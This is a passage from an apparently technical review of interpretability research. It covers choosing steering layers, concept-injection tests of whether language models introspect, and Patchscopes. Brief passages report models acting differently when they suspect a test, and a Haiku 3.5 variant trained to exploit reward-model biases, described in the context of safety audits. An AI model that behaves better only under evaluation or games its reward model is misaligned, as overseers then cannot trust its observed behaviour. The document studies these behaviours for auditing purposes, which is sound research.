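| Macar and colleagues | Gemma3-27B | 62 | Notice and name a concept | Layer 37 (60%) |

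Most of these peaks are between 40% and 70% depth, which gives some support to the middle-layer rule, but only if "middle" covers nearly a third of the model. The table can't show why the peaks differ, because the experiments used different models, vectors and measures of success, and only some varied the steering strength along with the layer.

Sweeping across layers with one fixed multiplier can also mislead, because hidden states and the vectors taken from them don't necessarily grow in norm at the same rate with depth. The layer that looks best may just be the one where that multiplier happened to be right for the size of the hidden states. Searching over strength and layer together avoids this.

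Macar and colleagues' results also suggest a more specific reason for the middle-layer peak. They replaced the output of one MLP at a time with its average from runs without an injection. Replacing the output of the layer 45 MLP reduced detection the most, from 39.0% to 24.2% when the injection was at layer 37, and it also caused the largest drop when the injection was at layer 29. A vector added after layer 45 would not reach that MLP. If this explanation is right, a good injection layer comes before the components that respond to the vector, and those components could be at different depths for different behaviours.

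### How much the best layer varies

Da Silva and colleagues ran the broadest test of whether a layer that works well in one model also works well in another. They searched every layer of up to 36 models for the best place to inject function vectors and task vectors, which both compress worked examples of a task into a vector. The original papers had found that clusters of early and middle layers worked. Across the larger set, the range of best layers varied widely between models and tasks, and some models didn't respond at any layer.

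Even at the best layer for each model and task, the results were often poor. Task vectors recovered at least half of the accuracy that the model reached with five worked examples in 69% of model-task combinations, but at least 90% of it in only 35%. Function vectors reached these two thresholds in 76% and 52% of combinations, after a long search over strength and the number of attention heads used to build the vector. Task vectors often did well at their best layer but badly on average across layers, so choosing the wrong layer could make a working method appear ineffective.

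Converting layer numbers to percentages doesn't solve the problem. GPT-J 6B and Qwen2 7B both have 28 layers, so layer 14 is halfway up in each, but task vectors worked reasonably well on all the tasks in GPT-J and failed on many of them in Qwen2. The researchers compared the models' layer counts, attention head counts, vocabulary sizes and other design features, and found no pattern that explained which models were hard to steer. Task vectors were somewhat more dependable in larger models, and worked fairly well in all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters.

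Function vectors and task vectors represent a task, whereas an ordinary steering vector represents a concept or a trait. Task vectors also replace the hidden state instead of adding to it. The best layer for a trait could be more stable across models than the best layer for a task, but the concept-injection experiments give little reason to expect this. Macar and colleagues injected at layer 75 of 94 in Qwen3-235B and mainly at layer 25 of 64 in OLMo-3.1-32B, which are depths of about 80% and 39%. These may not be the best layers, but their relative depths are far apart.

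A steering depth that works in one model, such as two-thirds of the way through its layers, may not work in another. If a vector has no effect at one layer, that is only weak evidence that the model lacks the concept or cannot be steered towards it. When researchers sweep 60 layers, the best one will look good partly by chance, so they should choose both the layer and the steering strength on prompts they don't use for the final evaluation.

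### One layer, several layers or all of them

Researchers can inject a vector at several layers instead of choosing just one. Lucchetti and Guha compared steering at one, three and five adjacent layers in StarCoderBase-7B, and five worked best. They take this as a sign that the model predicts types over several layers, so a vector added at one layer affects only part of that process.

The strength of the injection could also explain the result. Each layer $\ell$ receives its own vector $v_\ell$, the average difference between its hidden states for the original and edited programs. One addition moves the state, on average, to where it would have been for the original program. If the next layer responds as it would to that program, the difference at its output is already $v_{\ell+1}$, and adding $v_{\ell+1}$ makes it $2v_{\ell+1}$. By the fifth layer, the difference is five times its normal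 size. Real layers don't behave so neatly, but injecting at five layers is clearly a stronger push than injecting at one. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could compare the five-layer injection with a single-layer injection at up to five times the strength.

Anthropic's safety auditors steered Claude Opus 4.6 at every layer to control evaluation awareness, the model's recognition that it is being tested, because a model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in normal use. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the method. At each layer, the auditors took the difference in hidden states between a prompt stating that the model was being tested and a matched control prompt. They added these vectors to the residual stream at every layer, at strengths of up to 0.1 in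 either direction, where 1.0 equals the average norm at the middle layer. These strengths generally kept the output coherent.

A strength of 0.1 at every layer is not comparable with 0.1 at one layer, because the residual stream keeps what each layer adds. In a model with 60 layers, steering has added 30 vectors by the halfway point. If they all pointed the same way and nothing cancelled them, their sum would be three times as long as the average hidden state there. In practice, the vectors change direction with depth and later layers may undo some of the push, so the total is smaller, but it could still be many times 0.1. If the vector at each layer has the same absolute length, the lower layers get a relatively stronger push, because hidden states there tend to be shorter.

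Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured the effect with a natural language autoencoder (NLA), a pair of models that turns a hidden state into text and back. They counted how often the text mentioned a test. On six evaluations, steering at +0.1 raised this measure and steering at −0.1 lowered it. The audit had tested strengths from 0 to −0.1 on nine alignment evaluations. On six of these nine, the model showed almost no awareness of being tested, even without steering. On the other three, the NLA measure fell steadily as the steering became more negative, and so did the share of transcripts in which the model explicitly wrote that it might be in a test.

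The drop in the model's output is the more convincing of the two results, because a reading model that receives hidden states from a steered run may partly be describing the injected vector itself. Injecting the vector at every layer leaves no layer unaffected. If it is injected at only one layer, a researcher can at least compare that layer with the unaffected ones below it.

Injecting vectors at every layer makes sense for an audit, where the aim is to change the model's behaviour and it doesn't matter which layers caused the change. It is much less useful for finding out how the model works. If awareness falls, the cause could be the vectors in the bottom ten layers, those in the middle, or all of them together, and we can't tell from the result whether one well-chosen layer would have been enough.

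### Reading a concept and changing behaviour

A layer sweep combines two questions, where a concept is easiest to read from the hidden states and where adding its vector changes behaviour most, so it does not directly show where the model stores the concept. Because most sweeps compute and inject the vector at the same layer, a low point on the curve could mean that the vector represented the concept poorly, that later layers could not use it, or both. Lindsey makes this point about the curve for Claude Opus 4.1.

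A researcher could separate the effect of the source layer from that of the injection layer by varying the two independently. If vectors from layer 20 work well at every injection layer and vectors from layer 5 work at none, the concept is probably hard to extract at layer 5. If every vector fails when injected above layer 50, the limit is what the remaining layers can do with it. This would take far more runs than an ordinary sweep, and each vector would need rescaling to suit the activation norm at the injection layer.

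Some experiments show that the two depths can differ. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a poem whose first line ended in "grab it". The NLA, which read hidden states from about two-thirds depth, described a plan to rhyme with "rabbit" before the model had begun the second line. The team changed "rabbit" and related words to fit "mouse" throughout the description, then converted the original and edited descriptions back into hidden states. Adding the difference between these states at the line break, in the layer the NLA had read, changed the rhyme about half of the time, while replacing the whole state with the edited one had no effect.

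In Claude Haiku 3.5, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse", and the NLA read from a layer where earlier research had located the planning. For Opus 4.6, the team suggests that the plan may matter most at a different layer from the one the NLA read, that it may be spread over several tokens, or that the reconstructed state may have been inaccurate. The models differ as well as the layers, so the comparison doesn't settle which explanation is right. It does show that a concept can be readable at a layer where replacing the state doesn't change the outcome.

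In Gaperon-8B, by contrast, restoring the last token's state brought the French back at layers where the probes had not detected the signal. A researcher who chose the injection layer by probe accuracy would have skipped layers where an intervention worked.

The best layer for reading also depends on what the researcher is looking for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit the biases of a reward model, which scores a model's answers during training. Outputs from an NLA that read just below the midpoint mentioned reward-model bias, while outputs from one that read at two-thirds depth did not, although they often included particular habits that the bias had produced.

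For the same reason, the layer where steering works best is not a reliable guide to where a mechanism is. Lucchetti and Guha found that steering type prediction works best in the later middle layers, and they suggest that the mechanism is there. That is possible, but the components that use the vector may be in still later layers. In Gemma3-27B, injections at layers 29 and 37 both depended most on the MLP at layer 45.

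## Injecting a known concept to test self-reports

Language models readily describe their own thoughts, but researchers can rarely check the descriptions. The models have learned from many people's writing about their own thoughts, so they can give a convincing account without drawing on their hidden states. Concept injection lets researchers compare a model's report with a state they chose. If the model reports a thought about oceans when the researcher injects the vector for "oceans", and reports nothing without the injection, the report depends on the injected state.

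### Lindsey's experiment

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey tested Claude models with a short conversation. The user claims to be an interpretability researcher who can inject "thoughts" into the model's mind and will do so on half of the trials. Lindsey wrote the model's reply, "Ok," in advance. The user then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.

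Lindsey used 50 words, including "aquariums", "secrecy" and "bread". To make the vector for each word, Lindsey took the hidden state just before the model answered "Tell me about [word]" and subtracted the average for 100 other words. The injection began just before the question and continued through every token of the answer. Lindsey tried four strengths at layers throughout each model, with 50 trials for each combination.

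Claude Sonnet 4 graded the answers. To succeed, an answer had to be coherent and claim to detect a thought before naming the concept or something close to it. Naming the concept first counted as a failure, since the model could have inferred the injection from the word it had just written.

At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. None of the released Claude models claimed to detect a thought in 100 control trials. A 20% rate over 50 trials has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 33%, and choosing the best of many settings inflates the result a little. But the rate was a similar 18% when Lindsey changed the prompt so that a model that noticed nothing could talk about any concept. This also makes it less likely that the model claimed to detect a thought as a pretext for mentioning the concept.

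Random vectors had an effect only when they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and the model detected 9 in 100 of those. Reversed concept vectors worked about as well as normal ones at strength 4, but the words the model named, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", followed no pattern. The prompt also mattered. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the rate of affirmative answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of the 50 answers suggested awareness of the injection.

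### The steps from a report to self-monitoring

Suppose a model answers that it notices an injected thought about oceans. The conclusion that it monitors its own hidden states depends on at least four premises:

- The injection caused the report.
- The model did not work out the answer by reading text it had written under the vector's influence.
- The vector did not simply make the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question.
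- The model named oceans because it recognised the concept, and the vector did more than make the word "oceans" likelier.

Lindsey adds a stricter requirement, that the model internally registers something like "a thought about oceans" before it reports one. The experiment does not show this directly. Lindsey argues indirectly that an impulse to talk about oceans is not enough for the model to answer a yes-or-no question about injected thoughts, because the model must also recognise the impulse. Most of the objections concern whether a "yes" requires that recognition.

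The causal premise is the safest of the four, because the vector is the only difference between injection trials and control trials. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B claimed to detect 54% of injections and Llama 3.1 405B claimed to detect 32%. Neither gave a false positive, though Qwen had only 30 control trials and Llama only 50. These rates exclude incoherent answers and include detections where the model didn't name the concept, so they are not comparable with Lindsey's 20%.

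### Injecting only into earlier text

In Lindsey's main experiment, the vector stays active while the model writes its answer. The grading rule excludes answers that name the concept too early, but subtler traces in the wording could still reveal the injection. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) ruled this out by injecting concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, at layers 21 to 42 of 64, only while the model processed an opening message and a prewritten reply. They then removed the vector, asked about the injection and measured the probability that the next word was "yes". The model had written nothing under the vector's influence, so the concept could reach the answer only through the keys and values stored for the earlier tokens.

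With a plain description of the experiment, an injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%, a change too small to notice by reading the model's answers. The team then added a document that explains how earlier states can reach later computation and includes the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% with an injection and 0.8% without one.

This is good evidence that a model can detect an injection from stored states, but weaker evidence that the model used the explanation. When the team instead asked whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies with and without an injection) was 68% with no document and 84% with meaningless filler text, the best result of all 24 prompts. Falsely telling the model that the researchers had fine-tuned its weights worked about as well as telling it the truth.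 Any document helped in Qwen2.5-72B, but in Llama-3.3-70B the informative document reduced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

The small effect under the plain prompt may also understate what the model computes. Under the logit lens, the signal for "yes" appears around layer 48, comes close to 100% around layers 58 to 62 and then drops sharply in the last two or three layers. Lederman and Mahowald saw a similar late drop in their two models on trials where the model denied noticing anything.

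Lindsey's experiment with planted answers is further evidence that models use their earlier hidden states. Lindsey planted a word in the model's answer, then asked the model whether the answer was an accident. Injecting the concept before the answer made the model more likely to accept the word as its own, but injecting it during the later question did not.

### The push towards "yes"

To check whether injection made the model more likely to say "yes" to any question, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking 20 unrelated questions whose correct answer is "no", such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The model did not answer "yes" more often.

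Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, ran this control on Llama 3.1 8B and compared the model's scores for "yes" and "no" before softmax turned them into probabilities. The model's apparent detection accuracy reached 97.3% after the team corrected for its initial preference for "no", but the injection also biased it toward "yes" on the factual questions. At that setting, the score of "yes" relative to "no" rose by 3.19 on the detection question and by 3.22 on the factual questions. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999 and an average difference of almost zero. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports the same bias in the same model.

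Comparing scores can reveal a bias that counting answers misses. If $\Delta$ is the score of "yes" minus the score of "no", and the model must choose one of them, then

$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta}}$$

*Introspection or entropy?*, an analysis of 14 open models, criticizes Lindsey's control on the grounds that the same increase in $\Delta$ could flip a model's answer about an injected thought and leave its answer about breathing underwater unchanged. A model is presumably surer that people can't breathe underwater than that it has no injected thought. Adding 3 to $\Delta$ raises the probability of "yes" from 0.01% to 0.25% if $\Delta$ starts at $-9$, but from 12% to 73% if it starts at $-2$.

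The criticism also applies to some of the controls in *Latent Introspection*. The probability of "yes" on factual questions moved by less than 0.2 percentage points. Raising the probability of "yes" from 0.8% to 39.9% takes a push of about 4.4 in log-odds, which would only raise a factual question from 0.001% to less than 0.1%. The ambiguous questions, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, are a better control because they start near 50%, where the same push would take them to almost 99%. They moved by at most 8 points, so a uniform push towards "yes" doesn't explain the result. However, questions that the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, moved by up to 25.8 points, and under several prompts they moved more than the question about injection did.

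Lederman and Mahowald found a narrower bias. Injection barely affected most of Qwen3-235B's answers to blunt factual questions, but it had more effect on absurd questions written in the same format as the experiment. At layer 30, one of the best layers for detection, the model claimed to feel that it had hands in 29% of trials and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16.3%. Detection rates at that layer were higher than either figure, so a willingness to go along with strange claims doesn't explain all of the detections, but it could explain a good part of them.

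Lederman and Mahowald also showed Qwen a transcript of the experiment with another model and asked whether the researcher had injected a thought into that model. At many layers, Qwen answered "yes" about the other model as often as it did about itself, though it had no evidence either way. At some early layers it answered "yes" much more often about itself, which they interpreted in an earlier version of the paper as direct access to its own states. They have since lost confidence in that interpretation. When they asked Qwen about itself with an equally long transcript in the prompt, it answered "yes" as rarely as it had about the other model, so the length of the prompt may have caused the gap.

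### Lost confidence as an explanation

*Introspection or entropy?* proposes instead that injection makes the model less sure of any answer, shrinking the gap between "yes" and "no" towards zero, so a firm answer either way drifts towards the other. In the 14 models, the shift on each question depended largely on how strongly the model leaned one way before injection. In several of them, questions such as "Is the Earth round?" moved towards "no", which a push towards "yes" cannot explain. On average, the detection question moved only 0.013 further towards "yes" than the factual questions, which was not a statistically significant difference.

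That average combines very different results across models, from +4.14 in Qwen-1.7B to −2.83 in Qwen-32B. The analysis also pools seven depths, using the same multipliers at each, although detection works at some depths and hardly at all at others. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) found that concept vectors in Gemma-3-27B grow about twentyfold in length between layers 21 and 41, so the same multiplier can change the model's activations by very different amounts at different depths.

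Shrinkage can make "yes" at most as likely as "no". A model that starts at "no" therefore can't go above 50% "yes", which limits its balanced accuracy to 75% even if it never gives a false positive. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' vague question reached 84%, and their plain question about injected thoughts, asked with the informative document, reached 88.6% in Qwen2.5-72B. Macar and colleagues report that Gemma3-27B detected the vector for "trees" in 97% of trials. Lost confidence could explain many of the modest detection rates in open models, but it can't fully explain rates this high.

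### Noticing a thought and naming it

Correctly naming the injected concept is weaker evidence of introspection than it seems. If the concept is oceans, then once the model has written that it detects a thought about something, it may write "oceans" only because the injected vector makes that word more likely.

*Introspection or entropy?* tests whether a model's self-report depends on which concept is injected. The model is asked whether it detects a thought about oceans, while the injected vector is for either oceans or an unrelated concept, such as masquerades. In all 14 models, the two vectors pushed the answer towards "yes" by statistically indistinguishable amounts. The models seemed to respond to the presence of a vector, whatever its content.

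Lederman and Mahowald reach a similar conclusion from the wrong guesses in their experiment. "Apple" was the most common wrong guess for both models, making up about 75% of Qwen3-235B's 4,733 wrong guesses and 21% of Llama's. Lederman and Mahowald argue that a model with some access to the concept would make wrong guesses related to it. But they told their grader to be very lenient and accept anything in the same semantic neighbourhood as correct, so most related guesses would not have counted as wrong. The wrong guesses would therefore look unrelated even if the model had partial access to the concept.

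Their other experiments are more persuasive. When they stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, Qwen detected injections about as often as before, but it mentioned the concept much less when the injection was at layer 50 or above. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the answer, whereas correct names came after about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and about 43 words at layer 35. The vector seems to take time to move the model away from its default guess. Replacing the opening "Ok" with the name of the concept improved naming more than detection at every layer.

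The best evidence on the other side is from Pearson-Vogel and colleagues. They removed the vector before asking the model to choose the injected concept from a numbered list of nine, shuffled between trials. The answer was a digit, so a tendency to produce words about the concept would not have helped. Under the best prompt, a logit-lens reading at layer 62 identified "programming" 99.9% of the time, "death" 89% and "truth" 86%, but it never identified "cats" or "bread". Overall, the choice carried 1.66 bits of information about the concept, out of a possible 3.17.

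Lederman and Mahowald reply that this shows the effects of the injection persist, not that the model recognises them as an injected thought. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept the point, and note that the list task worked best under prompts where the model's detection was no better than chance, though in this model the prompts that improved one task generally improved the other.

### How Gemma3-27B detects an injection

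Macar and colleagues looked for the components responsible, using 500 concepts and mainly Gemma3-27B. The model gave no false positives with Lindsey's prompt or with a version that told it to be conservative because injections were rare. It gave some when the prompt hinted at what an injection might feel like or did not mention injection.

The team used transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders and break an MLP's computation into features. They found features that promote the answer "no", which they call gates. The gates are active in ordinary runs and become less active when a researcher adds a strong vector. When the team held the main gates at their ordinary activity during injection trials, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' activity from injection trials into ordinary runs made the model claim to detect an injection in up to 25.1% of those runs.

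A much larger group of features, numbering in the hundreds of thousands, suppresses the gates. The team calls these features evidence carriers, and most of them are in the layers just above the injection. Some respond to particular concepts (one for geological terms responds to "granite"), and others to general properties of text, such as interjections. Each becomes more active as the vector it responds to gets stronger. When the team removed the carriers' response to the injection, the activity of the most important gate roughly doubled.

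Many different carriers feed the same gates, so the circuit can signal that something is unusual without identifying it. Naming the concept relies on largely separate mechanisms in later layers. When the team began the model's answer with a claim of detection, the same change to the gates reduced correct naming only from 57.7% to 46.2%. The circuit is also more sensitive to some concepts than others. The model detected "trees" 97% of the time but never detected "monuments".

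These results also count against the idea that the injection simply pushes the model towards "yes". When the team removed the injection's effect on the 200 features that most promote "yes", detection did not change meaningfully. The team also injected the differences between pairs of easily detected concepts, in both directions. The model noticed both $A - B$ and $B - A$ in 23.3% of the pairs, although opposite vectors can't both point towards "yes". Lost confidence is harder to exclude, because opposite vectors could both make the model less confident. Many of the gates are active in ordinary negative answers, so it would be useful to know how much the same circuit affects unrelated questions.

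The ability seems to come from post-training, the stages that turn a model that only predicts text into an assistant. Before post-training, Gemma3-27B claimed to detect an injected thought about 40% of the time, whether or not one had been injected. In OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers published a checkpoint from each stage, false positives fell to almost zero only after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one. In short training experiments starting from the checkpoint before that stage, the detection rate ended up 14.4 percentage points above the false-positive rate after DPO, but 13.5 points below it after training on the better answers alone. The contrast between better and worse answers therefore seems to matter, though it is not clear why it would produce a detector of injected vectors.

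Post-training also seems to hide some of the ability to detect injected concepts. At strength 2, removing the direction associated with refusals from Gemma3-27B's hidden states raised the detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, while the false positive rate rose from 0% to 7.3%. The model both detected and correctly named the concept in 24.1% of trials, up from 4.6%.

### An altered state or an odd input

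A model could pass all of these tests by detecting that something is odd, without representing that its hidden states have changed. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that in Lindsey's design, "someone altered my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. They added trials with no injection, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept and related everything to it.

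Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often chose "injected thought" on these trials when the only other option was no intervention. This mistake is understandable, because a prompt telling a model to be obsessed with bread arguably does activate the concept of bread. The team then added a third option, that someone had manipulated the text. Even then, neither model could reliably distinguish a changed prompt from a changed hidden state. Llama performed close to chance and mostly chose injection, while Qwen mostly chose no intervention.

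To call a self-report introspective, Singh and colleagues want evidence that the model represents facts about its own representations, and they argue that accuracy alone can't provide it. A rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the norm of a state passed some threshold would detect injections reliably, but few people would call it introspection.

Localization tests avoid the yes-bias but face the same problem. Hahami and colleagues showed Llama 3.1 8B ten sentences, injected a vector into one of them and asked which it was. A general push towards "yes" doesn't help the model choose a number. The model was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, although its yes-or-no answers had shown no real detection. It could also tell which of two sentences had the stronger injection, with up to 83% accuracy. It could do both only when the injection was in the early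 layers. In a version with five sentences, every attention head in the layer just after the injection shifted its attention most towards the injected sentence.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) found that three models could identify which of ten positions contained an injected concept more often than chance, even with shuffled position labels. Accuracy was low when the concept's name was written into the text without an injection, so detecting a word that didn't fit does not fully explain the result. The study tested only concepts that had worked well in earlier trials, so its accuracy may not apply to concepts in general.

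Informal trials show why these results are hard to interpret. The experimenter asked two models which of five sentences contained an injected thought, but in some trials changed the text of one sentence instead of injecting anything. The table gives the share of answers that picked the changed or injected sentence.

| Change to one sentence | Qwen2.5-14B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Injected vector | 90.2% | 89.8% |
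| Typos | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| All capitals | 92.2% | 84.6% |
| Translated into French | 87.2% | 87.0% |
| None | 20.0% | 20.0% |

When one sentence had an injection and another had typos, the model chose the one with typos 94% of the time and the injected one 6%. Warning it that an odd-looking sentence might be a decoy made almost no difference. With a French decoy, the model chose the injected sentence 60% of the time. In a separate trial, Qwen2.5-14B picked the injected sentence just as well when asked which sentence was most abstract.

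The models clearly detect the injection in these trials, since they find it easily when nothing else stands out. But they seem not to distinguish it from other kinds of oddness, and they pick whichever sentence is oddest. Lindsey found that Claude models can copy a sentence while reporting a word injected over it, which is some evidence that they can distinguish text from injected content. But that experiment used separate prompts for the sentence and the word, so the model never had to identify which of two oddities came from an injection.

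### Training models to detect injections

Researchers can also train models to report injections. Macar and colleagues permanently added a single vector to Gemma3-27B and trained that vector on examples of correct reports. On 100 concepts not in the training data, detection rose by 75 percentage points and detection with correct naming by 55, with no false positives. The vector helped even when concepts were injected at later layers than the vector itself, and the same parts of the model remained important. The team concludes that the vector mostly made the model more likely to report what it could already detect.

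Rivera and Africa fine-tuned models to detect steering. On new concepts, the best model detected steering 95.5% of the time and named the concept correctly 71.2% of the time, with no false positives. The training also made the models less likely to refuse harmful requests, which fits Macar and colleagues' finding that refusal suppresses detection.

High scores after training show that the information is available in the hidden states and that a model can learn to report it. They are weaker evidence of what models do without such training, because fine-tuning may create a detector for this task. Singh and colleagues exclude fine-tuned models from their experiments for this reason. A trained model could also have learned to answer "yes" to any disturbance, so it would need the same tests with misleading prompts and misspelled sentences.

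A model can also learn a reporting task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, each example is a sentence with a label computed from the model's own hidden states, and the model has to predict the label of a new sentence. Singh and colleagues show that the meaning of the sentences was enough to predict many of these labels. When the labels came from a direction in the hidden states that was unrelated to meaning, the model did little better than always guessing the most common label.

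They make a similar objection to a 2026 experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues that combines examples in the prompt with an injection. The prompt contradicts a fact the model has learned, for example by giving Rome as the capital of France. The model then predicts how strongly its own layers favour each answer. Injecting a vector for the false answer raised the model's prediction for that answer and lowered its prediction for the true one, as would be expected if the model were monitoring itself. But a simple classifier given only the embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", predicted the labels at least as well as the models did. The model may therefore have based its predictions on the names themselves, perhaps on how common they are, and the injection may have changed those predictions.

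## Patching a hidden state into a separate prompt

In concept injection, the researcher chooses the concept that the vector represents, but the contents of a hidden state from an ordinary run are unknown. Using that state as a steering vector would show only how it changes the output. To read it, a researcher can copy it from the original run, write it over the hidden state of a placeholder token in a new prompt, and let a model continue the text. If the prompt leads the model to describe the placeholder, the continuation may describe what the copied state contains. This needs no training, because language models can already repeat or summarise what is in their prompts.

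Two teams published versions of this method at about the same time in 2024. Ghandeharioun and colleagues called theirs Patchscopes, and Chen and colleagues called theirs SelfIE.

### The Patchscopes framework

A Patchscope involves two runs. In the first, the subject model $M$ processes a source prompt $S$, and the researcher copies the hidden state $h_i^{\ell}$ of the token at position $i$ after layer $\ell$. In the second, the reading model $M^*$ processes a different prompt $T$, which has a placeholder token at position $i^*$. After the injection layer $\ell^*$, the researcher overwrites the placeholder's hidden state:

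$$\bar{h}_{i^*}^{\ell^*} \leftarrow f(h_i^{\ell})$$

The function $f$ can convert the state into a form that suits the reading model. If the reading model is another copy of the subject model, $f$ can leave the state unchanged.

The researcher can adapt the reading prompt $T$ to the question. "The capital of x is" tests whether a model can get the capital from a country's hidden state, while "Tell me facts about x" is more open-ended. A probe, by contrast, can output only the labels it was trained on.

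Moving the state to a new prompt also isolates it. In the original run, later layers could keep collecting information from the rest of the source prompt through attention. The new prompt lacks those tokens, so the output can depend on the source text only through the one copied vector.

### "Diana, Princess of Wales", layer by layer

Ghandeharioun and colleagues used this isolation to study how a model combines the words of a name. They gave Vicuna 13B, an early chat model, the text "Diana, Princess of Wales" and copied the hidden state at the last token of "Wales". The reading prompt listed three names with short descriptions, such as "Leonardo DiCaprio: American actor", and ended with "x". They replaced the hidden state of "x" with the copied one at the same layer and let Vicuna continue the pattern.

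| Layer | Gist of the description generated | What it seems to refer to |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | One of the UK's countries | Wales |
| 3 | A European country | Wales |
| 4 | A title for reigning queens and kings' wives | Princess of Wales, as a title |
| 5 | A title for the Prince of Wales's wife | Princess of Wales, as a title |
| 6 | Diana, first wife of Prince Charles | Diana herself |

When the state at "Wales" comes from one of the first three layers, the model describes only the country. By layer 4, attention has apparently added enough of "Princess of" to the state for the model to describe a title, and by layer 6 it has added "Diana". The logit lens can't easily show this, because it gives only next-token predictions, which are hard to interpret in early layers.

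The team repeated the test on the 200 most popular and 200 least popular subjects in a question-answering dataset, using the first ten layers. They measured how much the wording of each description overlapped with Wikipedia's. The overlap rose over the first five layers and then slowly declined, and it was much lower for the obscure subjects. The gradual build-up in the Diana example therefore seems typical, though word overlap is a crude measure of whether a description is right.

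### The logit lens as a special case

If the injection layer is the reading model's last layer and $f$ leaves the state unchanged, a Patchscope is the same as the logit lens. No attention layers remain after the injection, so the model only multiplies the state by its output matrix $W_U$:

$$p = \text{softmax}(W_U h_i^{\ell})$$

When a hidden state is injected at the last layer, the other tokens in the reading prompt make no difference. The tuned lens injects at this layer, but first applies a trained mapping $f(h) = Ah + b$ that approximates what the skipped layers would have done. Ordinary patching also fits the framework of injecting a hidden state into a second prompt. The Gaperon-8B experiment restored saved hidden states in a run with a noisy trigger, so its second prompt was a corrupted copy of the source prompt.

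Ghandeharioun and colleagues compared the two lenses with a Patchscope that runs the layers that the lenses skip. Its prompt repeats arbitrary tokens in the form "cat→cat; 7→7; x", which encourages the model to output whatever token the patched state represents. They took states from 2,000 texts in four models with 6 to 13 billion parameters and counted how often each method's top token matched the model's prediction. From layer 10 upwards, the Patchscope beat both lenses in all four models, with gains of up to 98% in layers 18 to 22. In the first ten layers, every method did worse, and the tuned lens was slightly ahead.

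The model may not have already settled on its prediction at layer 18, because the Patchscope runs the state through all the remaining layers, which may help produce the prediction. The prompt also helped, since results were generally worse when the team replaced the repeated examples with padding tokens, even though the state passed through the same layers.

### Attribute extraction and the choice of injection layer

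The comparison with probes used 12 tasks, such as naming a company's chief executive or a country's currency. For each fact, the team found sentences that mentioned the subject and copied the hidden state of the subject's last token from GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They patched it into a prompt such as "The largest city in x" and checked whether the answer appeared in the next 20 tokens. They used only facts that GPT-J could already complete from an ordinary prompt.

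With scores averaged over source layers, the Patchscope did significantly better than a probe on six tasks and significantly worse on one, with no clear difference on the other five. It scored 48% to the probe's 5% on chief executives, and 51% to the probe's 18% on currencies. It did worse at naming the category an object belongs to, scoring 55% to the probe's 66%.

But the team counted a Patchscope as correct if the answer appeared with any injection layer. GPT-J has 28 layers, so the Patchscope had 28 attempts at each question, while the probe had one. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one would succeed 76% of the time, since

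$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^{28} \approx 0.76$$

Attempts at neighbouring layers are far from independent, so the real inflation is smaller, but it could still be large.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2025) gives some idea of its size, using six of the tasks on Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy averaged 38% over source layers 1 to 15 with the any-layer rule, but fell to about 10% with source layer 15 and injection only at the first layer. The first layer may be a poor choice, so 10% probably understates what one well-chosen layer could achieve.

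They also tested how often repeated guessing would produce the right answer without any hidden states. They fine-tuned a subject model on facts about fictional people, with attributes assigned at random so that a name gave no clue to the answer. Patchscopes correctly named a person's favourite sport 24% of the time and favourite board game 27% of the time. An ordinary model that saw only text, and was given as many attempts as Patchscopes had layers, scored 19% on both. Because few sports are popular, a model that guesses 32 times will often name the right one.

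The any-layer rule favours the Patchscope, and so do other parts of the comparison. A probe can choose only among answers in its training data. Few companies share a chief executive, so the correct answer was rarely among them when the task was to name a company's chief executive, which is probably the main reason the probe scored only 5% on it. Six of the tasks had fewer than 40 examples. The result shows that Patchscopes can be useful where training data is scarce, but not that they read hidden states more accurately than a well-trained probe.

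Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested patching on two-step questions, such as who runs the company that created Visual Basic Script. Vicuna 13B could answer each step separately but often failed on the combination. The researchers copied the hidden state for "the company that created Visual Basic Script" and patched it into the part of the prompt that asks for the chief executive. Accuracy was 50%, compared with 20% for plain prompting and 36% when they told the model to think step by step. There were only 46 questions, and a question counted as correct if any combination of source and injection layers produced the right answer. With 40 layers, there are 1,600 possible combinations. The team presents the experiment as a proof of concept and notes that it required knowing where to split each question.

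As with steering, a fairer test would choose the layer on separate questions, but the scores may still be unstable. When Li and colleagues ran their evaluation one job at a time instead of in parallel on several GPUs, the average rose from 38% to 49%.

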